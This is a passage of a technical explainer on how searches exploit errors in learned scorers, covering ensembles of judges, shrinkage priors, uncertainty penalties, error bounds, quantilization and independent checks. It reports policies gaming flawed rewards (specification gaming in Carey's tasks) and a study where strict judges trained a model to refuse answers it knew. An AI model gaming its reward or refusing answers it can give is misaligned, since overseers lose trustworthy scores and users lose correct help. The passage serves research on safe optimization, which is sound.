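Ensembles helped on average in all three studies when the search was done by sampling, which covers only short distances. The one clear failure was the plain mean of models trained on noisy labels, which a more cautious rule fixed. When the search was done by training, an ensemble's score sometimes rose while quality fell, both with human preference data and with the math problems. A KL penalty delays this by keeping the search short. Diverse pretraining also delays it, because the models then share fewer errors for the search to find.

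A policy can pick up a shared error without moving far from its starting point. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Training lasted only 120 steps and included a KL penalty of 0.2. The reward was 1 for an answer that a judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". To teach the models some caution, the researchers made the judges strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

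The strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. One of the models correctly named just twelve such capitals in the 750 training questions, and one judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, even though none of the questions about them had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it hadn't forgotten the capitals.

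Here the judges underrated good answers instead of overrating bad ones, but the search still favored an option because the judge was wrong. Random errors did much less harm. When Yue and Vance added random rejections to the true answers until the model abstained equally often, it refused 50% of those capitals.

Combining judges didn't help. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. An equally strict majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the two models then refused to give 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. The problem wasn't visible in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate.

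## What must a correction assume when one model scores every option?

Any correction for a learned model's errors has to assume something the scores can't confirm, because an accurate model and a badly wrong one can produce identical scores. Depending on the correction, the analyst needs to know how much of a pattern in the scores is real, how large the errors can get, how often a trusted source of options produces harmful ones, or whether another measurement makes the same mistakes.

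### Where does the prior come from?

Shrinkage can allow for shared errors by replacing the scores V with

m + T(T + Σ)⁻¹(V − m),

where m holds the prior means, T the covariances of the true values and Σ the covariances of the errors. In the gravel yard, the robot's route depended on how much of the common pattern the analyst put in T, and only evidence from outside the scores could settle that.

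Christian Smith (not the Smith of Smith and Winkler), a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubts that people usually have this evidence. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he grants that the Bayesian correction may be excellent for an organization with plenty of past estimates and precise measurements of the results. But he calls it "unworkable" for most choices facing effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time), because the data don't exist. He uses "wrong-way reduction" to mean replacing a messy problem with a tidy formula that creates more problems than it solves.

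One of his examples is mass treatment for intestinal worms in places where most infections are light. The estimated benefits are extrapolated from a study in a place with far heavier infections and additional types of worm, and he doesn't think anyone can do this extrapolation reliably. GiveWell responded that it had looked for a way to adjust its models for the optimizer's curse but hadn't found a promising one.

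Readers argued about this at length in the forum discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. One replied that a prior is as hard to attack as it is to defend, and asked how anyone could adjust for the curse without at least implicitly using probability. Smith's own suggestions included favoring options that look good under several models. But choosing the option that looks good under the most models also selects for a high count, so that count is probably too high as well.

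Another reader supported Smith with an example about coins. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 fair coins but doesn't know they are fair, and her prior treats every long-run frequency of heads as equally likely. She flips each coin ten times. There is a 62% chance that at least one coin lands heads every time. Bayes' rule then gives that coin a posterior mean of 11/12, or 92%, although its true frequency is 50%. Adding more coins makes such a result more likely, even though she has followed the correction exactly.

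The reply was that her prior is at fault, and someone who expects coins to be fair should use a prior that reflects this. That is true, but it supports Smith's main point. The Bayesian guarantee holds on average over the cases the prior describes, so it is only as reliable as the prior. Meta could check its prior against 167 repeated experiments, but an analyst with a learned model can check her prior only if she knows the true values of some options of the kind the model may misjudge.

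Someone who distrusts the yard routes on instinct, without using the formula, is still guessing how much of the pattern is error. Trying several priors and choosing the option that wins under most of them doesn't avoid the guess, because the result depends on which priors are tried. Four of the five priors in the earlier gravel table favored the yard, but most would have favored the road if the table had included more rows near the top.

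### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

A planner can do without a full prior if it has a limit on the error of each score. Let f(x) be the score of option x and μ(x) its true value, and suppose the two never differ by more than u(x). The planner picks the option y with the highest f − u. Then for any other option x,

μ(y) ≥ f(y) − u(y) ≥ f(x) − u(x) ≥ μ(x) − 2u(x).

The outer inequalities hold because u limits the errors, and the middle one holds because the planner chose y. If x is the best option, the planner loses at most 2u(x) by choosing y instead. So if u(x) is 0.1, the loss is at most 0.2, even if the model overrates other options by 50, as long as u is at least 50 for those options.

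Two methods from 2020 apply this idea to offline planning, where the planner has only recorded data and can't collect more. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, subtracts a multiple of the model's estimated error from the reward at each simulated step. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, as turning highly uncertain transitions into dead ends, so the planner has no reason to use them. Both methods' guarantees require a valid bound on the model's error. In practice, both estimated uncertainty from an ensemble. MOPO used the variances the members predicted, and MOReL used the disagreement between their predictions.

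If all the members of an ensemble make the same mistake, an estimate of their error based on disagreement is too small, and subtracting a larger multiple of it from each score may not help. Suppose the ensemble scores a gravel route 4 and a road route 1.5, and the members' scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 on both. Subtracting any multiple of 0.25 lowers both scores equally, so the gravel route stays 2.5 ahead. If the standard deviation on gravel is 0.5 instead, the multiplier has to exceed 10 before the road wins. A multiplier that large would also reject many good options on which the members differ slightly.

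More recent work has had mixed results. Afrin and Shihab subtracted a multiple of the square root of the disagreement from the judges' average score, tuning the multiple on separate data. This raised the share of correct picks by less than one percentage point over the plain average, too little to distinguish from chance. Tian and colleagues' penalty, which compared a plan's actions with those inferred from the predicted states, worked much better on the Wall task. Such a penalty can catch an impossible movement even if every model in an ensemble would predict it, but it can't catch a wrong but plausible prediction.

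Huang and colleagues' 2025 paper on sampling responses also proposes a cautious method that tends to avoid responses the original language model rarely produces. This can protect against a shared error on unusual responses, where disagreement may be low, but not against a shared error on common ones.

### A limit on every error

The argument is even simpler if one number, ε, limits the error on every option that the search could reach. Let w be the option with the highest score and b the one that is truly best. Then

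μ(w) ≥ f(w) − ε ≥ f(b) − ε ≥ μ(b) − 2ε.

If every score is within ε of the option's true value, choosing the top-scored option loses at most 2ε, and its score overstates its value by at most ε. The loss reaches 2ε when the model overrates the chosen option w by ε, underrates the best option b by ε, and gives them equal scores. These bounds require no prior and no assumptions about how the errors are correlated or how extensive the search was.

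An error common to every option doesn't affect the ranking, so when only the loss matters, ε can be half the difference between the largest and smallest errors.

Average accuracy doesn't determine ε. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs, the errors on random plans had a standard deviation of 1, but ε would have to be 100, so the theorem shows only that the loss is at most 200.

Testing random options doesn't guarantee that the model's error is at most ε on every option. Suppose an analyst measures 3,000 random options and finds no error above ε. She can be 95% confident that fewer than one option in 1,000 has a larger error. But a million options could still include nearly 1,000 with larger errors, and a search for high scores will favor any that the model overrates.

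World models have the same problem, because the safe horizon depends on the worst one-step error. Small one-step errors can also add up to a large ε for whole plans. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, a simplified version of the limit in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* allows reversals of up to 100 times the worst one-step error at an effective horizon of 10, and up to 10,000 times at a horizon of 100.

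An analyst can sometimes establish ε if she knows how fast the error can change between similar options. She can then measure options at regular intervals and calculate how large the error could get between them. If she tries ten values of each adjustable number in a plan, this takes 100 measurements for a plan with two such numbers and 10²⁰ for a plan with twenty.

### Choosing at random from the top of a trusted distribution

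Another approach, quantilization, limits the search instead of the errors. Jessica Taylor proposed it as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It then picks at random from the top fraction q of this distribution, ranked by score.

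If the trusted distribution gives option x a probability of p(x), the quantilizer chooses it with a probability Q(x) of at most p(x)/q. Let c(x) be the harm that x does, which can't be negative. Then

expected harm = Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(x)c(x).

So choosing from the top 10% does at most ten times as much expected harm as choosing from the trusted distribution, and choosing from the top 1% does at most a hundred times as much. This holds even if the most harmful options have the highest scores, and whatever the correlations across options or models. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score, because when each option's probability is capped, a method maximizes expected score by giving the top-scored options as much probability as the cap allows.

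For example, suppose the trusted distribution is the set of routes that human drivers take. One route in 10,000 crosses a weak bridge and is worth −100, but the model scores all such routes above the rest. The other routes have normally distributed true values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model scores them correctly.

| Fraction q | Chance of choosing a weak bridge | Average true value | Average true value if there were no weak bridges |
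|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | −0.01 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| 3% | 0.33% | 1.93 | 2.27 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.64 | 2.67 |
| 0.1% | 10% | −6.9 | 3.37 |
| 0.01% | 100% | −100 | 3.96 |

A planner that takes the top-scored of a million such routes will almost certainly send the robot over a weak bridge. If there were no weak bridges, the planner would average 4.86, compared with 2.27 for a quantilizer with q = 3%, so the quantilizer gives up more than half of the available value when the model is right. Choosing q well also requires a rough idea of how much harm the trusted distribution does.

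Picking the best of N samples gives protection similar to a quantilizer's if the samples come from the trusted distribution. An option can win only if it is sampled, so its chance of being chosen is at most N times p(x), its probability under that distribution. The best of 100 ordinary routes averages 2.51, slightly less than the 2.67 for a quantilizer with q = 1%, which has the same limit on harm.

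A KL penalty protects much less against rare harm than a quantilizer does. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that penalizing KL divergence is equivalent to capping it. A quantilizer with a divergence of 1 has q = 37%, so it can make an option at most 2.7 times as likely. But a policy whose only limit is a divergence cap of 1 could raise the probability of a weak bridge from 0.01% to about 15%, because the cap limits an average and not the change in each option's probability.

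### What the trusted distribution has to be like

The quantilizer's limit concerns harm that is never negative, whereas a model's errors can go in both directions. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extended Taylor's guarantee to this case. Suppose the model overstates options from the trusted distribution by at most k on average, and never underrates any option by more than c. Then

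expected overstatement of the quantilizer's choice ≤ [k + (1 − q)c]/q.

The proof adds c to every overstatement, which makes them all non-negative, applies the limit on harm and subtracts c again.

A quantilizer can therefore overestimate the options it chooses even when its model is unbiased over the trusted distribution. If the model underrates 90% of the drivers' routes by 1 and overrates the other 10% by 9, its average error is zero. But a quantilizer with q = 10% may choose only from the overrated routes, which are overrated by 9 on average. If the model can underrate options without limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and Carey shows that only copying the trusted distribution has one. MIRI similarly warns that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad.

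Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a car earned reward for moving right, although the intended task was to reach a finish line. In another, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the intended task was to hop. The third used the score in a pinball game as the reward, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned to imitate the human attempts that earned the most reward under these flawed measures.

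Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than it each time. Compared with plain imitation of all the human attempts, a quantilizer with q = 1% did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. Pinball was one of those two, even though it was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The networks only approximated the top attempts, which may explain some of the gap. Carey notes that other researchers had independently used the same method in 2017 for planning with a learned world model.

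A quantilizer's protection weakens over repeated decisions. Suppose a harm occurs only if five decisions all go a particular way. A quantilizer with q = 10% can make each of those choices ten times as likely, and the harm 100,000 times as likely. Applying the method once to whole plans limits the increase to a factor of ten, but requires a trusted distribution of whole plans. This matters for world models because the failing plans in Tian and colleagues' cube task combined ordinary actions in ways that the model mispredicted.

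### Measuring the chosen option another way

An analyst can also measure the winning option another way, such as by driving the route. If the measurement's error averages zero and is unrelated to the model's error, the result is unbiased however extensive the search was, because the search could not select for the measurement's error.

If the model's error and the measurement's error are positively correlated, the measurement repeats part of the model's mistake. Suppose both errors are normally distributed, with equal variances and a correlation of r. When the model overrates an option by 5, the measurement then overrates it by 5r on average. With a correlation of 0.4, about the average that Kohli found between AI judges, the measurement overrates the option by 2, and the analyst sees a gap of 3 instead of 5. Scoring the option again with the same model amounts to a correlation of 1, so the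 analyst sees no gap. This is why Bastani and colleagues call such an evaluation invalid.

A good measurement of one option can also reveal a lot about similar options. In the gravel yard, timing one drive exactly would reduce the variance of the common error from 4 to 0.24, whereas scoring a thousand more routes with the same model barely helped.

### Why one noisy measure isn't enough

Suppose the analyst wants to know how much error several AI judges share, so that she can correct future scores. She needs a measure of true quality, and that measure will usually contain some noise. If judge j's error on an answer is e_j and the measure's error is η, the judge appears to be wrong by

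(true quality + e_j) − (true quality + η) = e_j − η.

Every judge's apparent error includes the same −η, so noise in the measure looks exactly like an error that all the judges share and doesn't affect their disagreement. If the noise is independent of the judges' errors and has variance τ², it adds τ² to the apparent variance of their average error.

Afrin and Shihab solve this with two measures whose errors, η₁ and η₂, are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. If e is the error of the judges' average score, the analyst calculates e − η₁ with one measure and e − η₂ with the other, then multiplies the two and averages the product over many answers. The terms containing η₁ or η₂ average to zero, leaving the average of e², the variance she wants. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, a single measure with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while the two measures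 together gave 0.623.

The method fails if the measures share the judges' biases. Suppose the judges and both measures all overrate long answers by the same amount. That amount cancels out of both e − η₁ and e − η₂, so the estimate doesn't include it, however large it is. Afrin and Shihab recommend using measures that work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate AI judge, rather than two similar language models.

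### A certificate that needed more data

Afrin and Shihab then tried to turn the two-measure estimate into a guarantee, or certificate, about the winner's error. They used two answers to each of 80 school math problems, and their two measures were whether the answer was correct and a reward model's score. For each measure, they subtracted its value from the judges' combined score for each answer, then took the difference between the two answers, which removed any error common to both answers. They multiplied the differences for the two measures, averaged the products over the problems, and halved the average.

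The typical estimate of the error variance was only 0.017, on a scale from 0 to 1. But an estimate from 80 pairs could be too low by chance, so the certificate adds a safety margin. With m pairs and 97.5% confidence, the margin is

4 × √[ln(40)/(2m)],

which is 0.61 for 80 pairs. The resulting limit on the winner's error was no lower than the largest error the scale allowed. This happened in all 855 combinations of judges, scoring rule and number of candidates. The margin falls with the square root of m, so reducing it from 0.61 to 0.017 takes about 1,300 times as many pairs, or roughly 100,000.

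Even 100,000 pairs would not have produced a useful limit for the best of 32 answers. According to the paper's formulas, the limit would still be at its maximum even if the variance were known to be exactly 0.017. A variance that small still allows large errors. It could come from judges who give full marks to one worthless answer in 59 and are otherwise accurate, and a search over 32 answers would find at least one such answer 42% of the time.

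Checking the answers that a search picks takes much less data. If the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, checking 100 of them estimates the average overstatement to within about 0.06. But that estimate applies only to that search, and a longer search may have a larger overstatement.

### Using one check many times

A check stops being independent when a search uses the check's results to decide what to try next. Machine learning researchers often train many models and keep the one that is most accurate on a validation set, which is data held back from training. As a commenter notes in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, the chosen model tends to be less accurate on new data than on the validation set. With enough models, the ones that score highest on the validation set can do worse on new data than some that ranked lower.

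The earlier limit on overstatement shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a search puts T yes-or-no questions to a check, such as whether the latest change was an improvement. It can end at no more than 2^T different options, one for each sequence of answers. If the check's errors have light tails and variance v, setting K = 2^T in √(2v log K) gives

overstatement by the check ≤ √(2vT log 2), or about 1.18√(vT).

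With v = 1, the overstatement after a hundred questions is at most 11.8. If the search instead used the check once to pick the best of 100 options fixed in advance, the limit would be 3.0. A search can get close to the first kind of limit. The search that flipped 10,000 inputs in turn asked 10,000 such questions, for which the limit is 118, and reached an error of 100.

Measuring the final option again with fresh data solves the problem only if the check's errors are random noise. If they are systematic, the analyst needs a different kind of check that the search has never used. She can use it for this purpose only once, because if the option fails and she resumes the search until something passes, the new check becomes part of the search.

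### The corrections compared

| Correction | Formula | Assumption about the error | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage with a full covariance | m + T(T + Σ)⁻¹(V − m) | The analyst knows how much of a common pattern is error | The prior treats a shared error as real value |
| Uncertainty penalty | Choose the highest f(x) − u(x) | u(x) is at least as large as the whole error, including the shared part | All the models agree on a wrong score, so u(x) is too small |
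| Limit on every error | Loss ≤ 2ε | No option within the search's reach has an error above ε | Tests miss a rare large error, and the search finds it |
| Quantilizer | Expected harm ≤ (1/q) × the trusted distribution's expected harm | The trusted distribution does little harm, and gains don't hide that harm in the average | The model underrates many options, or harm builds up over several decisions |
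| Separate measurement | True value ≈ measured value of the chosen option | The measurement's error is unrelated to the model's | The measurement has the same blind spot, or the search has used it repeatedly |
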